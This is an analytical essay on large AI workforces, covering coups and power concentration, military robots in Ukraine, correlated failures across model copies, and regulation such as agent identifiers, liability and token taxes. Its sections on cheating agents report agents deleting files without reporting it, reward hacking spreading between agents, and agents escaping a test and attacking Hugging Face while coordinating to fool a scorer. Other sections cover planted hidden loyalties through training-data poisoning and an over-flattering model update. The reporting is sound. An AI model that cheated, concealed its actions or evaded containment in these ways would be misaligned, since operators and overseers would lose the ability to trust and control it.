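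The effects would spread between institutions. For example, companies that grew rich from AI could lobby against limits on it, and the resulting policies would make them richer. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worse one, people can't compete with machines for land and energy, and they struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues don't think anyone has a workable plan to prevent this.

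*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power. This is a strong assumption, because a slow process gives voters time to notice and object. Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that the pressures on the economy, culture and the state would reinforce one another, which is plausible but hard to test.

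| | Who gains power | Whether anyone intends it |
|---|---|---|
| *Is Democracy a Fad?* | Economic and political elites | Elites protect their interests, but need no plot |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* | A head of state, official or laboratory leader, with few allies | Yes |
| *The Intelligence Curse* | States and companies that live on AI income | They stop investing in people because it no longer pays |
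| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Perhaps nobody, as AI systems make more of the decisions | No |

These accounts also depend on different amounts of automation. Garfinkel's argument and the intelligence curse apply fully only when most human labour has lost its value, far beyond the small changes in employment so far. A coup requires machines that can replace a few important groups, above all the armed forces, so it could become possible much earlier.

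### Whether a robot workforce is already an army

The think tank RethinkX claims that a country with enough robots to run its economy would also have an enormous army. *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army?* (RethinkX, 2026) argues that a warehouse robot could switch to guard duty or combat support with new software and equipment, without recruitment or months of training. Several armies have already put weapons on commercial four-legged robots from Unitree, which says it doesn't support this use. But RethinkX concedes that combat also requires weapons, tougher machines and secure command links, and Ukraine's experience suggests that meeting these requirements takes considerable work.

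Ground robots are now a routine part of the war in Ukraine. They carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. They mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded. Bidochko's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026) reports that combat makes up only 2% of ground-robot tasks in the 3rd Assault Brigade.

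Some robots already fight. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes how operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill a Russian squad of five. In *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, Tucha (2026) interviews the commander of a unit that carried out more than 60 robot assaults and special operations in nine months. Two explosive robots can do a job that would otherwise take up to eight people. The unit claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but that figure counts everyone the robots replaced, and most of them would presumably have survived.

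Larger attacks are harder. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reported in November that Russian drones had defeated the robots in one such assault. In *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), RAND expects ground robots to support infantry rather than replace it for the foreseeable future, partly because soldiers can climb, jump and wade where wheeled and tracked robots can't go.

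Robots also wear out or get destroyed quickly. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*, reports that ground robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, whereas they used to last 12 to 15. If that were true along the whole front, 25,000 missions a month would use up about 7,000 robots. At that rate, the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 would last little more than two months.

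Robots that survive in combat need regular servicing. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* describes a robot with a machine gun that held a position for 45 days with no soldiers beside it, but needed maintenance and reloading every 48 hours, or about 22 times in total. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* adds that spare parts are scarce and most Ukrainian brigades have no specialised robot unit.

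Communications may be the hardest problem. Designers built many early ground robots for a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through territory that enemy drones can reach. Russia jams satellite links, and a robot that loses its video feed can end up stuck in a crater. In the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, a veteran of an American bomb-disposal team recalls that their robot missions failed most often because they lost contact with the robot.

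A fleet of warehouse humanoids would therefore make a poor army against another state. It would be more useful to a ruler facing unarmed protesters, who have no jammers or attack drones and gather on paved city streets. The robots would still need a way to control crowds and someone to direct them, but they would need much less protection than at the front.

### How many machines one person controls

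Remote control keeps soldiers out of danger, but it still requires people. *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, says that most cheap drones still need at least one operator each. Older military drones can require 150 to 200 people each, including maintenance and targeting crews.

Software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer reduces the crew for a mission from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and an operator. Its founder told Defense One (2025) that units had used it in more than 70,000 operations. Ukraine's Arms Monitor, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, gives the size of the groups. If the crew stays at three, the ratios are:

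| Arrangement | Drones | Drones per crew member |
|---|---|---|
| Usual mission without Swarmer's software | 3 | 0.3 |
| Usual mission with it | 3 | 1 |
| Largest groups in combat | 8 | 2.7 |
| Largest test | 25 | 8.3 |

Another RUSI commentary says one person can control 100 drones today, although a 2007 study predicted a limit of five. But RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026) also finds that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. This is compatible with Swarmer's 70,000 operations if most involved only a few drones.

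Cargo flights are easier to combine under one operator. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which the operator marks an area on a map and the software plans routes for a whole group of drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, and the operator steers each only in the last few minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. The ministry doesn't give a ratio of drones to operators, but if each flight lasted 30 minutes and needed five minutes of manual control, one person could handle at most six drones at a time.

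These drones still depend on people for most important decisions. The chief executive of Ark Robotics estimates that no more than 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. This is partly deliberate. A Ukrainian official told Small Wars Journal that letting ground robots decide to kill would be very dangerous, because civilians still live in the areas where they operate.

The number of robots each operator can control determines how many people could still refuse an order. A force of 100,000 robots needs 100,000 operators if each controls one robot, but only 1,000 if each controls a hundred, and a ruler could choose those 1,000 for loyalty. If each mechanic maintained five robots, however, the force would also need 20,000 mechanics, any of whom could stop work or damage the machines. A small group therefore could not run such an army alone until robots also did the repairs.

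### Compute in place of population

For most of history, a country with more people could raise a larger army and collect more tax. In Shulman's scenario of an economy run by machines, population no longer affects growth, and a country's output depends on how fast it can copy its machines. According to 80,000 Hours, countries that delayed could face rivals whose economies were 10, 100 and eventually 1,000 times as large.

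Those ratios depend on the length of the delay. If two countries grow equally fast once they start, and each doubles its economy every $T$ years, a country that starts $d$ years late is smaller by a factor of

$$2^{d/T}$$

With a doubling time of one year, a country that starts one year late is half the size of its rival. A delay of about 3.3 years produces a tenfold gap, and a delay of ten years produces a thousandfold gap. If doubling takes five years, a ten-year delay produces only a fourfold gap. The gap would close if the leader ran short of energy or land and the latecomer kept growing, though the leader might have used its military advantage by then.

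Computing power can already supply some labour on a national scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Amazon's data centre in Indiana could run about ten million digital workers, nearly twice Sweden's workforce, but only on tasks within GPT-5's abilities, which exclude most of what an army or a government needs. Pilz and colleagues estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their data and China 15%, although China has four times as many people.

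Compute is a more fragile source of power than population. A country's people are spread across its territory, and other governments can't easily embargo them. An AI workforce may run in a few large data centres that depend on power lines and chips from Taiwan. An enemy could destroy the data centres or cut off their supply of electricity and chips.

Countries that rent AI labour from abroad would be even more exposed, because a foreign government or company could cut off their access. The US government has already restricted access to one leading model, Claude Fable 5. Ukraine controls many of its drones through Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. In 2022, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, declined a request to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. The damage would be much wider if a supplier withdrew AI workers that ran a country's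 hospitals and tax offices.

Renting would also weaken the country's tax base. The government Drago and Laine describe can tax its AI companies, but a country that rents sends much of that income abroad while its own workers earn less. It could reduce the risk of renting by using suppliers in several countries, or by keeping enough chips to run an open-weight model in an emergency. Such a model would be months behind the best ones, which matters more for fighting a war than for processing tax returns.

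### What could still restrain rulers

Courts and parliaments have stopped attempts to seize power, but they needed people to respect their decisions. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force. Members of parliament got inside and voted 190 to 0 to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it within hours. When investigators came to arrest him on 3 January, his guards blocked them. On 15 January most of the guards stood aside, and in April the Constitutional Court removed him from office. Robot guards programmed to obey Yoon might not have stood aside, whatever the courts decided.

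In a federal country, a plotter would also have to deal with regional governments. American governors command their states' National Guard unless the president takes control of it, and states run their own police. That independence would be a much weaker check if they all bought robots from a company the plotter controlled. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

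Competition between AI companies would help in a similar way. A laboratory that planned to take power would have to act before its rivals caught up, and the rivals' models might help expose the plot. But a coup can take only days, so a lead of a few months might be enough, and competition would offer little protection against a government that could give orders to all the companies.

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic observes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to refuse to help, as some of those people might have. AI systems could refuse more consistently than people do, because if one copy refuses an order, the others probably will too. A ruler then couldn't search for obedient units, as China's leaders did in 1989. But the ruler could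 switch to another model, retrain the model to comply, or split the plan into tasks that look harmless.

An AI designed to refuse unlawful orders also has to judge which orders are unlawful. If it refused too readily, it could stop an elected government from doing its job, and its developer would gain political power that nobody voted for. Limiting refusals to clear cases, such as an order to arrest judges who ruled against the president, would reduce that problem but miss a gradual seizure of power.

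Wide ownership of AI companies would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work, which they could use to pay for lawyers, newspapers and opposition parties. But shareholders rely on courts to enforce their rights, and a ruler who could enforce his orders with robots could ignore the courts and take their shares. A publicly owned fund has a similar weakness, because whoever controls the government controls the fund. Ownership would protect people best if they acquired it while rulers still needed their labour and taxes and could not confiscate it without facing strikes or mutinies.

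## When every worker shares the same fault

If one copy of a model refuses an unlawful order, the others probably will too, and they will probably also make the same mistakes. Suppose a thousand payroll clerks each have a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule. If they read it separately, about ten will get it wrong, and almost certainly no more than thirty. If a thousand identical copies of a model read the rule, there is a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of errors is still ten, but an employer can cope with ten errors far more easily than a thousand. The main weakness of a workforce made of copies is this kind of correlated failure, in which many workers make the same error because they share a model or a supplier.

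Shared faults also make checking less effective. If three checkers each miss 10% of faults, together they miss only 0.1% if they are independent, but still 10% if they are identical, because they all miss the same ones. The middle column below assumes that half the faults each checker misses are ones that none of the three can detect.

| Number of checkers | Independent | Half of misses in common | Identical |
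|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% | 10% |

Real copies fall somewhere in between, because models choose their words partly at random and agents see different files. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how similar the errors of agents running the same model were on a set of 50 forecasting questions. If the average correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then $n$ forecasters are worth about

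$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The measured correlation was about 0.68, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and a million would be worth less than 1.5. Human forecasters would also make some errors in common, since a surprising event catches nearly everyone out.

### Models from different companies make similar mistakes

An operator could try to avoid correlated failure by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the mistakes hundreds of models made on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%.

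Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which can make it harder to use two excellent models to check each other. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this pattern, because the best models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. But the shared errors also affected grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted mistakes it would have made too.

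*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These figures exaggerate how much the models' faults overlap, because the study defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome. By that definition, two independent forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) describes the opposite mistake. If all the models in a comparison are alike, their agreement can look like a sign that the questions are hard, and the comparison can miss how much the models have in common.

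People don't make fully independent errors either. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using various models and three programming languages. Of 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screening and were then run on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. Many of the common failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which can mislead people just as easily.

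### When every employer takes the same advice

Correlated errors can also harm people outside the firm that uses the AI. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that choose between their own recruiters and a common algorithm for ranking job applicants. Suppose the algorithm is slightly more accurate than either of two firms' recruiters but ranks one excellent candidate near the bottom. If both firms use it, neither hires her, though one might have noticed her if they had used separate recruiters. Because the algorithm is more accurate, each firm can gain by switching to it, even though the two together end up with worse staff.

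Kim and colleagues simulated this with real CVs, having 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same applicants. If every firm had used the same model, 75% of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a model at random from a group of 20, about 20% got no interview. If the firms' rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.3%, but that is a poor ideal because competent recruiters would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave in the hiring markets it models. Individual applicants can still be harmed, however, if every firm rejects them for the same bad reason.

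### Agents that cheat and copy each other

A flaw in training can give every copy of an AI system the same bad habit. Gray Swan, a safety-testing company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. The last column of the table shows what each rate would mean for an operator with 10,000 agents that each get one such chance to cheat a day.

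| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheats a day among 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 80 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 410 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 800 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 5,090 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 6,280 |

Real work would probably offer fewer temptations to cheat than the scenarios Gray Swan wrote to test for it. But the problem extends beyond a few badly trained models. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK's AI Security Institute ran through its cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that the models often failed to admit it afterwards.

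Agents can also pick up cheating from one another while they work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% did. Rejecting cheats was only partly effective, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Agents that start out behaving differently can therefore end up with the same fault, which is a separate problem from the diffusion of responsibility seen in agent teams.

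The most serious known case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved message board as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) puts the number of agents in the thousands. OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune (2026).

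Tieman and Markou (2026) point out in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that few of the agents involved refused to take part. A human conspiracy of that size would be very hard to keep secret. If each of 1,200 people had an independent 1% chance of alerting management, the chance that nobody would do so would be about six in a million. With 1,200 agents that all respond to a situation in the same way, the chance that none would alert management could be close to 99%.

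### Tampering, stolen access and bad updates

A spy agency that bribes a clerk gains whatever that clerk can see or do, but if it bribes someone who can alter a model's training, it may gain influence over every copy by planting a hidden loyalty. Such a loyalty could help plotters stage a coup, and a rival company might also want one, to make the model leak designs or weaken products. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, and that this number hardly changed as the models got larger. But the model only learned to produce gibberish after a certain phrase, which is much simpler than a loyalty, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones have.

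An insider at the operator's company could do something similar without altering the model, by changing an instruction file that all the agents read. Someone who stole an administrator's password could give the agents new orders directly. Companies can limit the damage by giving each agent access only to what its task requires and by having two people approve any instruction that goes to the whole workforce, but both precautions also slow legitimate work.

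A software update can cause widespread failures even when no attacker is involved. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update in under 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many machines by hand, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An update to an AI model can also change its behaviour without stopping the model from running. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and began withdrawing it three days later.

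Robots can also cause physical harm. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several Unitree robots, including the G1 humanoid, that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take full control. A compromised robot could then infect others nearby on its own. If each infected robot infected one more every ten minutes, a single robot could compromise a warehouse of 500 in about an hour and a half. Robots at other sites would be out of range unless someone carried an infected one there. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

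### When the supplier cuts off access

A workforce can also fail because its supplier stops providing it. On Friday 12 June 2026, customers around the world lost access to Claude Fable 5, three days after its launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), an order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 and the related model Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users the order covered, so it switched off both models for everyone.

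Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company argued that the technique had revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). However, the risk intelligence company RANE (2026) notes that Fable 5 would now fall back on the older Claude Opus 4.8 for some routine tasks, including coding.

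Anthropic's other models kept working throughout, so most customers could continue with a weaker one. Opus 4.8, for example, succeeded about half as often as Fable 5 on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. An order against the whole company would have done far more damage, and customers would have had just as little warning. Employers sometimes lose all their staff at once, as in a strike, but they can usually see it coming and negotiate.

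A supplier's safety rules can also hinder customers when they most need help. While Hugging Face was investigating the attack by OpenAI's agents, it ran into the safeguards of leading American models. Axios reports that the company used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

### Forgetting how to do the work

People can take over from failed machines only if they still know how to do the job. Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, argues that firms can lose this ability without noticing. Managers stop hiring because AI output looks good enough to replace staff. The firm then gradually loses the people who understand why its systems work as they do, and who could diagnose an unfamiliar failure or train a successor. Routine work continues as before, so the loss shows only in a crisis.

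Rohde's paper draws together other research and doesn't measure how quickly firms lose skills, but some direct evidence comes from medicine. A 2025 study in Poland followed experienced doctors who had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they did so in 22.4%. The study compared periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall. The doctors had used AI for only a few months and were still performing colonoscopies themselves. A firm that handed over the whole job for ten years would presumably lose much more skill, and roughly a third of its experts would have retired if careers last thirty years.

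### What protection costs

Using several models helps even when their errors are correlated. When Ron and colleagues combined their programs in threes and took a majority vote, average failures per million cases fell by two thirds, from 387 to 131. Their figures imply that the average would have fallen to about 0.3 if the programs had failed independently. But 68% of the trios had no failures, and an agent can write two extra programs cheaply.

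The gains are smaller when several models have to answer every question. Tieman and Markou looked for models that construct their answers differently, using a file-compression program to compare them. If two models' answers compress much better together than separately, they share a lot of structure. Panels of five models chosen for their differences gave wrong majority answers to 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels whose members were equally accurate. Five models cost roughly five times as much to run as one, so this makes sense only for decisions where an error is expensive. Tieman and Markou found little variety to exploit among the 38 models they tested, even though these came from 20 providers.

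Using more suppliers also gives attackers more ways in. If each of three suppliers has an independent 1% chance of being compromised in a year, there is only a 0.03% chance that at least two are compromised, which is how many an attacker would need to control a majority vote. But if all three see the operator's secrets, the chance of a leak rises from 1% with one supplier to about 3%. A second supplier may also have no spare chips during an emergency, because the first supplier's other customers will want them too.

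Staged updates are a cheaper safeguard. An operator with a million copies could install a new version on 10,000 of them first. If each copy did one job a day and the update damaged one job in 1,000, about ten damaged jobs would appear on the first day, while the other 990,000 copies kept running the old version. The operator would still have to recognise the damage, which can be difficult. For example, OpenAI's small-scale trials of the flattering GPT-4o looked good because users liked it. The operator would also miss a hidden loyalty that became active only after the trial. Staging a security fix has a further drawback, because it leaves most of the workforce exposed for longer.

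Keeping people who can do the work costs the most. Suppose a firm replaces 100 employees who each cost $100,000 a year, but keeps ten of them for a total of $1 million a year. If those ten could prevent $5 million of losses in a serious outage, keeping them would pay only if such outages happened more than once every five years. Many firms would probably risk going without them, especially if customers bore some of the losses. The ten would also need to do real jobs regularly to stay in practice, and they could cover only a tenth of the work. Fable 5 was unavailable for 12 working days, which would have left the firm with nearly 11 days' worth of unfinished work if it had no other model to use.

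### Correcting every copy at once

Uniformity also makes faults easier to repair. A hospital whose nurses are misreading a dosage chart has to retrain each of them, and some will forget. A developer that corrects a model corrects every copy that switches to the new version. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs, and its successor, Opus 5.5, cheated in 4.1%. The newer model's true rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, but even 7.8% is well below the older model's score.

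Changing the model may not be enough if agents have already picked up the fault from their shared notes. In Vaid's experiments, agents worked on a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record. An operator would also have to clean up the notes and restart the affected agents.

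A shared fault is also harder to notice. A manager often discovers a clerk's mistake because the clerk's figures differ from a colleague's, but if a thousand copies of a model all make the same mistake, their figures agree. If each copy processes 50 insurance claims a day and nobody spots the error for 20 working days, the insurer would have a million claims to review, even if the developer could correct the model in an afternoon.

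## How such a workforce could be limited, taxed and held to account

A government can count a firm's employees from its payroll. An AI workforce has no payroll, but a large one needs electricity, a model and chips, which are usually rented from a cloud company. Each supplier knows something about the operator and can stop supplying it.

| Point of control | Who could act | What they can see | How an operator could avoid it |
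|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Chipmakers, governments | Buyers, numbers of chips, power use | Smuggle chips or rent them abroad |
| Model providers | AI laboratories | Instructions, outputs, spending | Steal accounts or use open-weight models |
| Cloud accounts | Cloud companies | Customer, payments, amount of computing | Use shell companies or several clouds |
| Robot makers | Manufacturers | Buyers, serial numbers, sometimes location | Buy second-hand or replace the software |
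| The operator | Courts, regulators | Purpose and records, if they can get them | Falsify records or move abroad |

Computing power is the hardest of these to hide. On Epoch AI's median estimate, a million digital workers need about 69,000 H100 equivalents. In a data centre like Amazon's in Indiana, that much computing power would draw about 100 megawatts, which requires a large grid connection. A thousand would need only about 69 chips, which fit in a few racks. Controls on chips could therefore stop someone from secretly running a million digital workers, but not a thousand.

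The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, although it has changed the rules several times. Chinese companies can get around the restrictions by renting chips in other countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to such remote access.

Cloud companies could also check the identity of large customers, as banks do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, note that the biggest cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training or inference. The checks would have to establish who owns each customer. Otherwise, if they applied only above 1,000 chips, an operator could avoid them and rent 10,000 by opening twenty accounts of 500 under different company names. Model providers could use similar checks, which might have let Anthropic keep Claude Fable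 5 available to Americans in June 2026.

### What open-weight models change

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back or see what people do with them. Refusals, bans and monitoring by providers therefore only delay a determined operator's access to the newest skills, by roughly nine months in 2026.

An operator needs chips to run any model, whoever made it. With 700 H100s, it could run about 10,000 digital workers at GPT-5's level, and downloading the model for free would not increase that number. Limits on computing power weaken, however, as models become more efficient. If the computing needed for a given skill fell tenfold in a year, the same 700 chips could run about 100,000 digital workers. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would affect ordinary businesses.

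### Tying an agent to a responsible person

An agent's behaviour doesn't show who sent it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, list hiding one's identity as one reason people will want agents to deal for them. Identifying the model doesn't help much either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that agents from the same release share a digital fingerprint, although they may work for thousands of operators.

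Chan (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, therefore proposes an identifier for each running instance, such as a single chat session. An aircraft similarly has its own registration number as well as a model name. Chan considers identifiers most useful where agents could have large effects, for instance by making payments or contacting people. A full scheme could work like this:

1. A person or company proves its identity and registers.
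2. Each of its agents receives a cryptographic key linked to that registration.
3. The agent presents a credential when it makes a payment or agrees a contract.
4. The business on the other side checks the credential and turns away agents without one.
5. If the agent causes harm, investigators trace the credential to the person responsible.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests making businesses share liability if they fail to check. The businesses wouldn't normally learn who was behind the agent, but investigators could. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a gentler proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to give legal protections to operators who also register an agent's function, data access and degree of autonomy.

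China has gone furthest in linking AI agents to people. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national system there that verifies each person once and then links their agents to them. Subagents inherit their parent agent's link if they use the same connection to outside tools. This makes a large workforce easy to register, but when an agent causes harm, the link may identify only the person it belongs to and not the agent itself.

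The United States has no such system. *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, even federal agencies lack a unified way to establish an agent's identity. Companies can buy their own tools, such as the one described in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026), which controls what agents may do and offers optional hardware monitoring. A criminal would leave such monitoring off, and identifiers do not stop an agent from breaking into a network or posing as a person.

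### Liability and human approval

Liability gives operators a financial reason to check their agents' work, which they lack if they can leave the loss with a patient or tenant. In OpenAI's GDPval tests, about 1.8% of GPT-5's attempts contained a catastrophic error, and an expert check cost $86. If checks caught every such error, they would save a liable operator money when the average loss per error exceeded about $4,800.

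Some companies have tried to blame the software. In 2024 Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own incorrect advice about refunds, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously. A court in Hangzhou, by contrast, found that a chatbot's promise of compensation did not bind the company running it.

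From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised product liability rules make manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, even if they weren't negligent. Individuals can claim for injury, damaged property or lost data, but businesses can't claim for lost profits.

Liability works badly against an operator that cannot pay for the damage it causes. A company with $100,000 could run a thousand agents that cause $10 million of damage. Compulsory insurance would help, as it does for drivers. But insurers would find copies of one model hard to cover, because a single bad update could produce thousands of claims at once.

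The law can require a person to approve some decisions. In California, for example, only a licensed doctor or other qualified professional may refuse treatment on a health insurer's behalf on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. Such rules do little good if the person signs without reviewing the decision. Someone who has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, so a rule would also need to limit how many decisions one person can approve in a day.

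Robots need further rules because they can injure people. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing American, British and EU rules, which were written for industrial robots and self-driving cars, leave gaps for machines that learn and act on their own. It recommends mandatory testing and certification. Governments also worry that a foreign manufacturer could spy through its robots or disable them with an update. American law already restricts federal purchases of Chinese drones, and members of Congress have proposed doing the same for ground robots, including humanoids, though private firms could still buy them.

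| Tool | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | Proposed in 2024 for cloud companies' foreign customers | No general duty for cloud companies | Real-name registration for online services |
| Agent identifiers | No national system | Duty to tell people they are dealing with AI | National system linking agents to people |
| Liability | Mostly state law | Strict liability for defective software from 9 December 2026 | Mostly general civil law |
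| Human approval | Rules for particular decisions | Oversight of high-risk AI from December 2027 at the earliest | Judges, not AI, must decide court cases |
| Foreign humanoids | Proposed limits on federal purchases | Safety rules for all makers from January 2027 | 20% price preference for domestic goods in public purchasing |

### How a token tax changes a firm's choice

About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, according to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they make no profit. If machines replaced many workers, the government could lose revenue while the economy grew.

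Irwin and colleagues give a formula for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of the economy's output:

$$\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is capital's share of income and $\varepsilon$ measures how much people reduce their taxable work when taxes rise. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the maximum falls from 46% of output when labour receives 60% of income to 5% when labour receives 5%.

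A token tax would tax machine work directly. In August 2026, three members of the House introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which went to committee. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever was greater (Osmonbekov, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, 2026). The rates would rise once unemployment passed 5%, and the money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. In remarks quoted by TaxProf Blog, the bill's lead sponsor, Greg Casar, argues that AI use, unlike corporate profit, would grow along with the unemployment it caused.

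At the starting rates, the tax on AI revenue would raise little. Labour taxes bring in about $3.9 trillion of the roughly $5.2 trillion the US federal government collects each year, so replacing 1% of them would take $39 billion a year. A 3% tax would raise that much only if annual AI revenue reached $1.3 trillion.

The effect of a token tax on jobs depends on how much of the cost of AI work comes from tokens. Suppose a firm can pay a freelancer $600 for a project, or first spend $150 on tokens for an AI attempt and $28.50 on checking it, then hire the freelancer only if the attempt fails. If the AI succeeds 31% of the time, trying it first costs an average of $592.50, which saves the firm $7.50. A 10% token tax adds $15 to the attempt and raises the average to $607.50, so the firm goes straight to the freelancer. She now gets every project instead of 69% of them. The government collects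 no token tax, and each project costs the firm an average of $7.50 more than before the tax.

If the AI succeeded half the time, trying it first would cost $478.50. The same tax would then raise $15 a project without changing the firm's choice. On GDPval's office tasks, where GPT-5's tokens cost 76 cents and checking the work costs $86, even a 100% tax would raise the success rate at which AI starts to save money only from 24.0% to 24.2%.

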